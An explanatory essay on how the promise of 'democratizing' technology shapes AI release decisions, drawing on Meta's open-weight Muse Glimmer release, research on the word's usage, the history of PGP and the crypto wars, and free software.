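# How the promise of democratizing technology shapes AI release decisions and the reaction to them

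## What does it mean to say that a release democratizes a technology?

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an AI model that anyone may download and run on a personal computer. The same day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that advanced AI is safest when as many people as possible have it, because a small group with sole control of it would have too much power over everyone else.

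Zuckerberg's case is a recent form of the democratization argument, which holds that developers should release a tool because wide access gives ordinary people power that a few would otherwise hold. Programmers made this argument for strong encryption in the early 1990s. Advocates of free software, home-printed guns and do-it-yourself biology have made it too, and several AI companies now give it as a reason for publishing what they build. What the argument means in practice depends a good deal on what the developer releases.

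### What a developer gives away

An AI model such as Muse Glimmer is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its designers choose the structure of the calculation but not the numbers in it, which are called weights. A computer sets the weights during training by working through enormous amounts of text and adjusting them little by little until the model predicts the text well. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains this division between designed rules and learned weights for readers outside computing. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, meaning weights and any similar learned numbers, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), an announcement by Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts downloadable models. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and a strong enough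 computer can run the model without the developer's help, and can train it further for purposes the developer never had in mind.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. People use it through an app or through a paid interface that their own software sends requests to. Anthropic's Claude works this way. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, change the model or shut it off.

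Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and the code. An open-source model has to meet a higher standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

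Few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data information that the definition asks for. Models that fall short may still be called open source. Hugging Face introduced Muse Glimmer that way, and its licence, Apache 2.0, lets people use, change and redistribute it. But users do not get everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, so it is an open-weight model. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) treats openness as a spectrum. He counts the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2 as open source and puts Nvidia's Nemotron models part of the way along, since Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all of it. The distinction matters for claims about power because someone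 who has only the weights can run the model and retrain it, but cannot check what it learned from or build another like it.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists several options between a closed model and a free download: a developer can approve applicants one by one, let outsiders query the model on a hosted service, or publish some components and keep others back. Developers can also stage a release, moving from weaker to stronger versions or from few to many users while watching for misuse. Each pause lets the developer see what people do with the model before deciding on the next step, and gives institutions time to prepare.

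Monitoring for misuse helps only with weights that a developer has not yet released. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily than from a closed one. For these reasons, the research priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include testing a model for worst-case misuse, such as deliberate retraining for harm, before anyone publishes the weights. A developer that releases open weights in stages can therefore cancel later stages but cannot undo earlier ones.

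Withholding code can also fail to keep a technique from the public. Seger and colleagues recount that Google Research withheld the code for a technique that clones a visual style in generated images, because it feared that people would use the images to mislead. Eleven days later, one person had rebuilt the technique on a freely downloadable image model and published the result.

### The argument in steps

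Written out, the democratization argument runs like this:

1. The tool gives power to whoever can use it.
2. A few people or institutions hold that power now, or soon will.
3. Releasing the tool gives the power to many.
4. Therefore the release is democratic.

Zuckerberg follows these steps nearly in order. He first imagines that only one person has an AI lawyer better than any human one, and that this person wins in court even when wrong on the merits. He then imagines that everyone has one, and concludes that the courts would be fairer than they are today. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity and business competition, and likens the outcome to the checks and balances of democratic government.

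Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, offers a more concrete version. He works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, and he describes a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses a closed model, her requests pass through a company's servers, where the company can read them and a government can later demand them. If she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, her requests stay there. The power at stake is the ability to plan without the state listening, and a closed model on a company's servers cannot provide it on the same terms.

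Even so, the claim that release gives power to many needs more support than either author provides. Gladstein grants that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants that activists need. His dissident must own a good computer or borrow someone else's server, and a borrowed server brings back part of the privacy problem. Zuckerberg relies on equality in his courtroom example, where the result is good because everyone has the same lawyer. But for cyberattacks and bioterrorism he relies on inequality, because he expects police, armies and other defenders to run the same models on far more computing power and so stay ahead. If he is right, safety depends on how much computing power each side has as well as on access to the model.

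Zuckerberg's idea of distributing AI is also ambiguous. People can download Muse Glimmer, but much of the rest of his plan consists of free or cheap services that Meta would run for billions of people, with an auction to allocate extra computing power among those who pay. Users of these services gain a capability, but Meta can still change or withdraw the model. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) noted on the day of the release that Meta put an open licence on the lightweight model, while promising developers a way to access the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Meta also said it intended to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark.

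### Four things "democratizing AI" can mean

By early 2023, Stability AI, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face had all declared a commitment to democratizing AI. Seger and colleagues noticed that people who used the phrase were often talking past one another, and they distinguished four meanings of it.

Democratizing use means making a tool easier for a wide range of people to obtain and operate. People used the word this way about 3D printers in the early 2010s, as did Microsoft when it promised to take AI out of the ivory tower and build it into every application. Lower prices, simpler interfaces and, in some regions, better internet connections all help.

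Democratizing development means helping more people build and alter AI systems. Publishing weights is one of several ways to do this. Hugging Face, with funding from the French government, coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers who spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer tools for building models without writing code.

Democratizing profits means spreading the money that AI earns. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. The proposed remedies have little to do with access to models. They include taxation, a universal basic income and the Windfall Clause, under which a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful share of its profits once they passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's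 economic output. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratisation"?*, a later summary by Seger, broadens this category from profits to benefits.

Democratizing governance means giving the people AI affects a say in whether and how it is built, used and shared, and by whom. Legislation, public hearings and citizens' assemblies can all do this. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot and hear from experts before they recommend a policy.

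Democratizing a technology's use, development or profits means widening access to them, while democratizing its governance means giving people a say in decisions about it. Those people may choose restrictions, as democratic countries have done with speed limits, firearms and prescription medicines. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI systems for discovering drugs. Such systems can also find new toxins for chemical weapons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having one. The public might therefore license a few laboratories to use the system and require that the resulting medicines reach everybody. This policy would restrict use but still be democratic in the governance sense.

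Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered for download in 2022, widened use of the technology but bypassed democratic governance. Anyone who accepted the terms could run it on their own computer and modify it. Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive, defended the decision as the alternative to leaving the world's most powerful technology with "a centralised, unelected entity". Seger finds this ironic because Stability AI was itself a single unelected company, and it decided on its own that everyone should have a tool capable of making art and, with easy modification, fake and damaging images of real people. The people who might appear in those images had no part in the decision. A citizens' assembly might have made the same choice, but none had the chance, so the company could not claim democratic authority for the release.

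Meta's arrangements in 2026 go somewhat further. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This limits his discretion if the directors use their power, but it gives the public no role, and Zuckerberg acknowledges that he still controls the company.

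Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other meanings of democratization. They hold that wider access has democratic value only where it matches what the affected people want, and that a speaker who merely means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". Some philosophers likewise reject equating access with democracy.

### How researchers use the word

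Seger and colleagues worked from selected quotations, which cannot show how common the loose usage is. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in natural language processing (NLP) and machine learning (ML) research in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*.

They searched papers from before 24 November 2023 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. They extracted every sentence containing the letters "democra", except references to Democrats, and got 4,203 excerpts from 1,709 papers. Most of these revealed nothing about the writers' own ideas of democracy, because they were names such as the Syrian Democratic Forces, tweets in a dataset or bibliography entries. An automatic filter, whose exclusions one author checked, cut the number to 2,273.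 They then read the rest by hand and kept 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

Two of the authors separately read the first 300 excerpts without fixed categories, resolved their differences, and then coded the rest. They found four themes. The most common by far was democratizing something (213 papers), followed by things that democracy needs or benefits from (67), dangers to democracy (58), and mathematical definitions of democracy, for example as a majority vote among programs (35). The two coders agreed almost perfectly on the explicit themes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.973, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

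Writers in the sample who discussed democratization associated it with access, ease of use and lower cost, whereas the other writers associated democracy with debate, deliberation and collective decisions.

One author reread the 213 papers and recorded what each proposed to democratize, what would bring this about, and to what end. The writers named no cause in 59% of the papers and no goal in 75%. The most common cause was a saving in computing power, followed by data and lower cost. The usual goals were use without expertise and, somewhat circularly, access. One group of writers said they would democratize "the cost of pretraining". To check that short excerpts were not misleading them, Subramonian and colleagues read 30 of the papers in full and found none in which the writers considered what they were democratizing or planned how to do it. In the whole sample, 181 papers cited nothing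 from outside computer science, mathematics and linguistics, and another 88 cited only one such work.

Subramonian and colleagues conclude that "democratization" in these fields is a misnomer for access. They ask researchers either to draw on the long scholarship about democracy and explain what they are democratizing and how, or to write "access" instead. They worry that "democratization" makes it look as though the public has gained some control over AI when it has gained only a cheaper tool.

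The two headline percentages are slightly uncertain because a single reader did that part of the coding, mostly from a sentence or so per paper, although the full readings point the same way. A larger limitation is that the sample contains research papers up to November 2023 but no company statements. A researcher presenting a cheaper training method may use the word "democratize" in passing, while a company defending a release has reason to explain its goals, as Zuckerberg did at length, and to choose carefully which goals to state.

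Evidence on company and press language is thinner. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the large-scale study of AI discourse as still relatively small. A newer analysis of news coverage by Hänggli and colleagues, summarized in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that coverage of AI rose sharply after 2022 and gave much more attention to progress and economic consequences than to ethics. Journalists did most of the framing, followed by industry, with political voices at the margins. Given this, it would be unsurprising if "democratization" in the press mostly meant what companies mean by it, but the analysis as summarized did not test that. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) critiques the word but does not count its uses. It concludes that "democratization" means broad access for businesses, without control by self-organized communities. It considers such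 control conceivable for small specialized systems but illusory for large language models, given what it takes to build them.

### Four questions for each case

A developer may use the word "democratize" carelessly and still do a great deal of good by releasing a tool. Whether the release did good is a matter of fact, and the same four questions apply to encryption software from 1991 and to a model from August 2026.

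Anyone can in principle download a freely released tool, but using it directly may require an expensive computer, technical skill or a good deal of patience. Gladstein's remark about phones illustrates that the people with the strongest claim to a tool sometimes can't easily run it.

Many people who benefit from a release never use the released tool itself. They use a product or service that an intermediary, meaning another company or group, has built with it. The intermediary may then hold some of the power that the developer meant to spread, including the power to charge for the service or end it.

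The people a release harms may not be the people who benefit from it. For example, an image generator benefits its users but can harm the people whose faces appear in fakes. A fair account of the harm considers marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If the same fakes were already easy to make, the release is responsible for less of the damage.

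A developer can close a hosted service, and a court can order a website to delete a file, but neither can withdraw the copies already on other people's machines. If a release can't be withdrawn, a developer who misjudged the harm has to rely on the law, better defences, or help for the people who were hurt.

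## What did the release of strong encryption do for ordinary people?

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Boulder, Colorado, gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can read it. Intelligence agencies and large companies already had encryption this strong, and Zimmermann wanted everyone else to have it too. On the manual's title page he called it public-key cryptography "for the masses".

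Older ciphers use the same key to lock and unlock a message, so two correspondents first need a safe way to share the key. Zimmermann pointed out in *PGP User's Guide* (1991) that if they already have one, they hardly need a cipher. Public-key encryption solves this problem by giving each person two keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can lock a message with Alice's public key, but only her secret key will open it, and nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. In RSA, the method PGP used, the public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The secret key is another exponent, d. To send Alice the number m, a correspondent raises m to the power e, divides by n and sends the remainder. Alice recovers m by raising that remainder to the power d, dividing by n and taking the new remainder. For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message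 4 becomes 31, because 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. When Alice raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, the remainder is 4. Anyone who can split n into its primes can compute d. Splitting 33 is trivial, but it was infeasible to split the numbers of about 300 digits that PGP offered in 1991.

### Why Zimmermann gave PGP away

Zimmermann worked for the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign for part of the 1980s. In *The Early Roots of PGP*, he dates the idea for PGP to 1984, when he wanted to protect human rights abroad and grassroots political groups at home. A 1991 US Senate anti-crime bill included a non-binding statement that makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law authorized it. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, originally part of the program's manual and updated in 1999, Zimmermann says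 this measure led him to release the program for free. The measure failed soon afterwards.

Zimmermann sent PGP to a couple of friends to distribute. According to Johnson, in *The Crypto Wars*, the announcement appeared on Peacenet, a network for political activists, and a few hours later on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards. In the manual, he asked readers to give copies to all their friends and upload the program to as many bulletin boards as possible. He also published the source code under a free-software licence. He left it to each user to obtain a licence from the company that held the rights to the RSA patent.

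Zimmermann argued that e-mail is much easier to monitor than paper mail. Police have to intercept each letter and steam it open, so they do it only when a case seems worth the labour, while a computer can search everyone's e-mail for keywords with almost no effort. He compared the old method to fishing with a hook and line and the new one to fishing with a driftnet. Encryption makes reading other people's mail laborious again. He also wanted people with nothing to hide to encrypt, since an encrypted message attracts suspicion if nobody else sends them, just as a sealed envelope would if everyone else sent postcards. Wide use would also make encryption harder to outlaw, which is why he wrote that "using PGP is good for preserving democracy".

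He then made the democratization argument almost word for word, saying that intelligence agencies, defence contractors, oil companies and big drug traffickers had good cryptography, while ordinary people and grassroots political organizations mostly did not. This is also a claim about marginal risk, because if the most dangerous criminals already had strong encryption, publishing it would help everyone else and add little to what those criminals could do.

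The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and privacy advocates brought together by Eric Hughes, John Gilmore and Tim May, were more defiant. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated March 1993, Hughes defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He did not expect governments or corporations to grant this power out of kindness, so the cypherpunks would write the software themselves and give it away worldwide. He did not much care whether others approved, because nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. In Seger and colleagues' terms, this was a plan to democratize the use of cryptography while ignoring its democratic governance. But Hughes also admitted that privacy reaches only as far as other people's cooperation. For example, a person can encrypt a letter only to someone who has a key.

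### The government's response

American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. PGP reached other countries without one. Zimmermann (2001) recounts in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that US Customs took an interest shortly after version 2.0 was released in September 1992, and he became the target of a criminal investigation. He had hoped that PGP would spread to places where people needed protection from their own governments, but he could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped prosecutors prove intent (*PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, 2021). Prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him.

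The export rules covered software on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, so anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The investigation of Zimmermann had meanwhile made PGP better known.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced its own encryption product, the Clipper chip, which used a classified algorithm from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. Each chip had its own built-in key, and the government kept a copy in escrow for use when the law allowed. AT&T put the chip into its secure telephones. Clipper would have given many people strong protection against criminals and business rivals but none against the government, which held the keys. The computer industry opposed it, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow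 while keeping the encryption. Officials called the scheme voluntary, but Louis Freeh, the FBI director, said that year that he would seek legislation if Clipper failed to win support and private encryption blocked the bureau's wiretaps.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. Federal district judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in *Bernstein v. United States* that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, and a divided appeals panel sided with Bernstein in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before more judges. The government loosened its export rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a binding appellate ruling that code is speech.

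In late 1999 the administration announced that it would abandon most of its export restrictions on encryption, and they collapsed in 2000. Zimmermann credits the spread of PGP together with years of public protest and industry pressure. It is hard to establish how much each contributed. Software companies were losing foreign sales to the rules, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect card numbers, so the government would have had commercial reasons to give way even if PGP had never existed.

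### Could ordinary people use PGP?

Reason's *Code Blues* (1994) credited PGP with making public-key cryptography easy for "the average computer jockey". In a study published in 1999, Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar tested whether people new to public-key cryptography could use PGP 5.0, a later version with buttons and menus in place of typed commands. The twelve participants were aged 20 to 49 and experienced with e-mail, but none could describe the difference between public-key and ordinary cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign, who had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted e-mail. This meant creating a pair of keys, publishing the public one, fetching the colleagues' public keys and encrypting the message with them. Participants had 90 minutes, the manuals and a tutorial on the e-mail program.

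Four of the twelve participants managed it. Three sent the secret unencrypted by accident, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so the people they were writing to couldn't read it. One never worked out how to encrypt anything. The sample was small, and Whitten and Tygar designed the test to find severe usability problems, so it cannot show what share of the public would fail. But when participants got stuck, the experimenter answered their e-mails in the role of a colleague, and a lone user at home would not have had that help.

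A later replication went worse. In September 2015, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail, for *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*. Ten pairs of friends, all students, sat in separate rooms. One of each pair had to send the other some encrypted tax details, and the other had to reply with an encrypted code. Only one pair succeeded. They took the full 45 minutes, and one of them had studied public-key cryptography before. Seven pairs encrypted with the sender's own key, a mistake Whitten and Tygar had reported in the 1999 paper *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*. One participant e-mailed his friend his secret key and its password, which defeats the whole system. Another student said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Mailvelope averaged 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability scale.

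Some people did use PGP when the stakes were high. Zimmermann reports that it helped evacuate 8,000 civilians safely during the Kosovo conflict, that human rights workers in Guatemala used it to protect witnesses to war crimes, and that the political resistance in Burma used it in the 1990s. These are his own accounts, some of them second-hand, and nobody has counted these users. The accounts are plausible, though, because people in danger have reason to take the time to learn about keys. Zimmermann also had in mind ordinary people with private matters such as taxes and love affairs, but most of them did not take the time to learn.

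### What happened to the crypto dream

By 2013 encryption was legal and widely available in the United States, yet companies and governments were collecting more personal data than ever. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains why in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* (2013) by separating encryption for security from encryption for privacy. Encryption for security succeeded because everyone involved had a reason to cooperate. For example, a shopper, an online shop and a bank all want to keep the shopper's card number from thieves. Encryption for privacy often protects a user from the company or government that runs the system, which has no reason to help.

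Narayanan then describes two visions of encryption for privacy. One was the cypherpunks' hope that it would weaken governments and remake society. He thinks this failed mainly because most people in democracies broadly accept their governments and don't want tools to undermine them. Demand is higher under oppressive governments, where he credits Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, with real success against censorship.

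The more modest vision was to build privacy into everyday services so that people kept roughly the privacy they had before computers. In Part 2 (2013), Narayanan blames its failure on several obstacles together, and rejects the usual explanations that nobody wants privacy and that cryptography is too slow. Few users or executives know what cryptography can do. Cryptography is also hard to implement correctly, and a 2009 study found that eleven popular web services had a flaw that every cryptography course covers. Companies earn money by reusing personal data, and he thinks only regulation is strong enough to change that. People also trust large companies more than cryptographers assume, and worry more about stalkers, employers, insurers and nosy neighbours than about the state. Finally, he writes that consumers will not use the software unless it hides key management completely.

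Narayanan was probably too pessimistic about demand for protection from governments. The second part of his essay appeared in the May/June 2013 issue. In early June, newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, which gave ordinary users and technology companies a new reason to care about surveillance. His view of keys proved right over the next few years.

### How encryption reached most people

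In April 2016 WhatsApp announced that it had switched on end-to-end encryption for every message and call among its more than one billion users. Only the phones at either end can decrypt a message, so the company cannot read it. The phones create and exchange their keys automatically. WhatsApp used a method that the developers of Signal, a smaller messaging app, had published openly. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, began doing the same for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023.

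Encryption of websites spread in a similar way. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began offering websites free certificates in late 2015. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right site before the two set up an encrypted connection. Let's Encrypt reported in February 2020 that 81% of web pages were loaded over encrypted connections, up from 58% in June 2017. These connections stop people on the same network from reading the traffic, but the website still reads everything the user sends it. So the most widespread kind of encryption is what Narayanan calls encryption for security. Messaging apps come closer to what Zimmermann wanted.

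Most people therefore got strong encryption from intermediaries, who choose the default settings, write the updates and can remove the protection. Zimmermann's release contributed to this mainly indirectly, by helping to defeat the export rules and teaching programmers how to build encryption software. A retired NSA official told him in 2004 that when PGP first appeared, the agency had particularly feared that it would teach programmers this.

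### Who was harmed

Encryption rarely injures anyone directly. The main complaint is that it hides evidence from the police, and the longest-running U.S. measure of this is the annual count of court-ordered wiretaps. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) cited the 2015 figures to dispute the Obama administration's warnings that encryption increasingly obstructed investigators. Wiretaps had encountered encryption in only thirteen cases that year. The figures in U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* are very different, as the table shows.

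| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Wiretaps that met encryption | Share | Police could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | at least 4 |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 22% | 425 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 26% | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% | 486 |

The rows combine federal and state figures from The Intercept and from U.S. Courts, whose counts exclude foreign-intelligence surveillance.

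The rise fits the spread of messaging apps much better than the release of PGP. By 2015, strong encryption had been free to anyone for 24 years, but almost none of the suspects whose phones police were tapping, most of them in drug cases, had used it. That complicates Zimmermann's claim that big traffickers already had it. Perhaps the biggest did, but most people under investigation, like everyone else, began to encrypt only when their phones did it for them. Giving away a difficult program therefore added little risk compared with the large effect of making the same protection automatic.

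These counts do not measure how many investigations failed. A wiretap that meets encryption on one app may still pick up ordinary calls, and police can use informants, seized phones and records of who contacted whom. Arrests from wiretaps rose 3% in 2025, to 5,633, although judges authorized 24% fewer taps. The figures may also understate the problem, because prosecutors sent in no data on 329 of the taps authorized in 2025, and police may not bother to request a tap on someone who uses only encrypted apps. Wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, but not all of that is due to encryption. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 1,157 taps in 2024 and 416 in 2025, and explained that it had been clearing a backlog in 2024.

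The debate has also widened from live messages to data stored on devices, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Law Enforcement and Technology*. The official numbers on locked devices have been less reliable. While arguing for new laws, the FBI repeatedly said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 it admitted to the Washington Post that it had counted many devices more than once because it had drawn on several databases. The true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

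Some organized criminals paid specialist suppliers for encryption. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and French and Dutch police broke into the network in 2020 by planting software on the phones. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2023 that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests and exposed the messages of more than 60,000 users. The FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service, ANOM, which led to more than 800 arrests in 2021. These cases show that police can sometimes reach encrypted messages by attacking the phone or the supplier, without breaking the cipher or weakening everyone else's phone.

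The hardest case is child sexual abuse. Companies that can read their users' messages scan them for known images and report matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, the first full year after Messenger began encrypting by default. Part of the drop occurred because companies had begun to bundle many reports of the same viral image into one. After adjusting for this, the centre counted 29.2 million incidents in 2024, still about seven million fewer than the year before. Encryption probably caused some of the remaining fall, but the figures alone don't show how much.

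People also dispute how much harm a lost report does. Facebook said in 2021 that more than 90% of the material it had reported in two months of 2020 was the same as, or similar to, material it had reported before, and that copies of six videos made up more than half. A fall of several million reports might therefore mean far fewer lost leads. But a few of the lost reports might have led police to a child who is being abused now, and nobody outside the companies and the police can tell how many such reports encryption hides. The children in the images bear some of the harm from the release and get no benefit from it.

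### Whether governments could take it back

The US government could not recall PGP once people had copied it, and the publication of its source code as a printed book made that certain. Governments have since pressured intermediaries instead, because they can order one company to change its service.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's Home Secretary can issue a secret order, called a technical capability notice, requiring a company to change its products so that the government can carry out surveillance. Apple received one in February 2025, according to *Tell your MP*, a campaign page from Liberty, one of the groups that challenged the order. Apple then withdrew Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups end to end, from its UK customers. An estimated 40 million people in the UK use iCloud, though Liberty gives no figure for how many had turned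 the feature on. Liberty, Privacy International and two individuals took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. *UK Tribunal Confirms Secret Apple Encryption Order* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the tribunal's ruling in November 2026 forced the government to confirm publicly that the order exists. The director of Big Brother Watch (2026), another campaign group, called the judgment "seismic". The contents of the order remain secret, and the final hearing is likely to be in 2027.

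The European Union, by contrast, has moved away from scanning encrypted messages, at least for now. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have made companies scan them for child sexual abuse material. Member states and the European Parliament have argued over it since, and *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reported that a sixth round of talks ended on 29 September without agreement on scanning private chats. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the proposal. They still disagree about how far companies may scan unencrypted messages on their own initiative and whether a judge must approve scanning. An interim regulation keeps voluntary scanning of unencrypted services legal until April 2028, and the next talks are due on 8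 December 2026.

A determined user in Britain can still encrypt her files with a descendant of PGP before uploading them to iCloud, and no order to Apple will stop her. Most iCloud customers will not do that, for the reasons Whitten and Tygar found. A free release that nobody can withdraw thus protects skilled and motivated people, while everyone else depends on what a company is willing and legally able to offer.

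### How far the comparison with AI goes

Advocates of open-weight models often cite the 1990s dispute over encryption, and some of the parallels are good. Copies of a model's weights are as hard to recall as copies of PGP were. A closed model resembles the Clipper chip in that it gives people a strong capability while someone else keeps the means to see what they do with it. The encryption case also suggests that few people will run a downloaded tool themselves, and that most who benefit will do so through an intermediary's product.

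The comparison between encryption and AI is weakest on harm. Encryption only keeps information from people without the key. Ransomware gangs can use it to lock a hospital's files and demand money for the key, but most of the harm comes from what it conceals. A general AI model can write the ransomware, pick the targets and draft the threatening letter, and it can also fake a photograph of someone who has never used the model. Police who can't read a message may still catch the sender in other ways, but a person shown in a fake photograph has already been harmed.

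The balance between attack and defence also differs between encryption and AI. Narayanan notes that the ciphers of the 1970s for the first time let someone with modest computing resources write a message that could resist attack by governments. A home computer can encrypt a message in a moment, while breaking it may take more computing power than anyone has, so a poor user's encryption can be as good as a rich one's. With AI models, whoever has more computing power can run a stronger model, or more copies of the same one. Zuckerberg relies on this inequality when he predicts that police and armies will stay ahead of attackers. It may make society safer, but it also means that a free download does not give its user anything close to equal power.

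Outsiders can also check encryption software more thoroughly than AI models. Zimmermann designed the main cipher in the first version of PGP himself. Because he had published the design and all the code, cryptographers could find weaknesses in the cipher, and version 2.0 replaced it. Weights let outsiders test a model's behaviour, but nobody can yet read them like code and rule out a dangerous ability. Encryption still does what it did in 1991, whereas each new generation of models can do things the last one could not. Thirty-five years of tolerable experience with PGP therefore cannot show that the next open-weight model will be safe to release.

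The history of encryption supports Gladstein's argument more than Zuckerberg's. Gladstein's dissident, planning a protest on her own laptop, would get much the same protection from a downloaded model as from PGP. Zuckerberg's AI lawyers and cyberattackers act on other people, and the history of PGP doesn't show who would win if everyone had them.

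## What happened with free software, hacking tools, printed guns and home biology?

Eight years before Zimmermann gave away PGP, Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, started a campaign to give people control over all the software they use. Security researchers, gun-rights activists and amateur biologists later made similar promises about their own tools. The results differed greatly, partly because the tools did different things and partly because people needed different skills and equipment to use them.

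### Two arguments for free software

Stallman announced GNU, a free operating system, in 1983 and began work on it the next year. He then set up a charity to support it, the Free Software Foundation, which was founded on 4 October 1985 according to its *Forty years of commitment to software freedom*. By "free" he meant freedom rather than price. Stallman's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* defines a program as free if its users may run it, study it, change it and pass on copies with or without their changes. His main licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to give its users the same freedoms, an arrangement known as copyleft.

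A second group argued for the same programs on different grounds. Netscape announced in January 1998 that it would publish the source code of its web browser, and on 3 February some programmers met in Palo Alto to discuss how to persuade other companies to do the same. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), they wanted a name without the philosophical and political associations of "free software", and chose "open source", which Christine Peterson had suggested. In its 1998 *OSI Launch Announcement* (web copy, 2007), the Open Source Initiative based its case for open code on reliability, cost and strategic business risk. At a meeting of developers that spring, speakers credited open development with much of the internet's basic software and with PGP, according to InternetNews' *Open Minds Meet at Freeware Summit*.

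Only Stallman's argument is a democratization argument. He holds that whoever controls a program has power over its users, so users should control it themselves. The open-source argument doesn't depend on concerns about power, since a company can publish code simply because outsiders will find its bugs.

Supporters of free software and of open source disagree about closed programs that work well. An open-source enthusiast might happily use one, while Stallman would reject it and help to write a free replacement. He also objects to devices that run only software digitally signed by the manufacturer. The owner of such a device may have the source code and a licence that lets her change it, but she cannot run her changed version on the device. He writes that many Android products include Linux with this restriction.

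The practical argument won over more companies. Lambert, who compares the two traditions when he teaches about open AI models, notes that the permissive licences common in open source let a company put the code into a closed product, which copyleft forbids.

### Who changes the code

In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), the MIT economist Eric von Hippel says that innovation becomes democratic when the users of a product can develop what they need for themselves. These users include companies. Boeing uses machine tools to make aeroplanes, so a better tool that it builds for its own factory counts as user innovation. Innovation can therefore become more democratic in his sense without any private individual gaining power.

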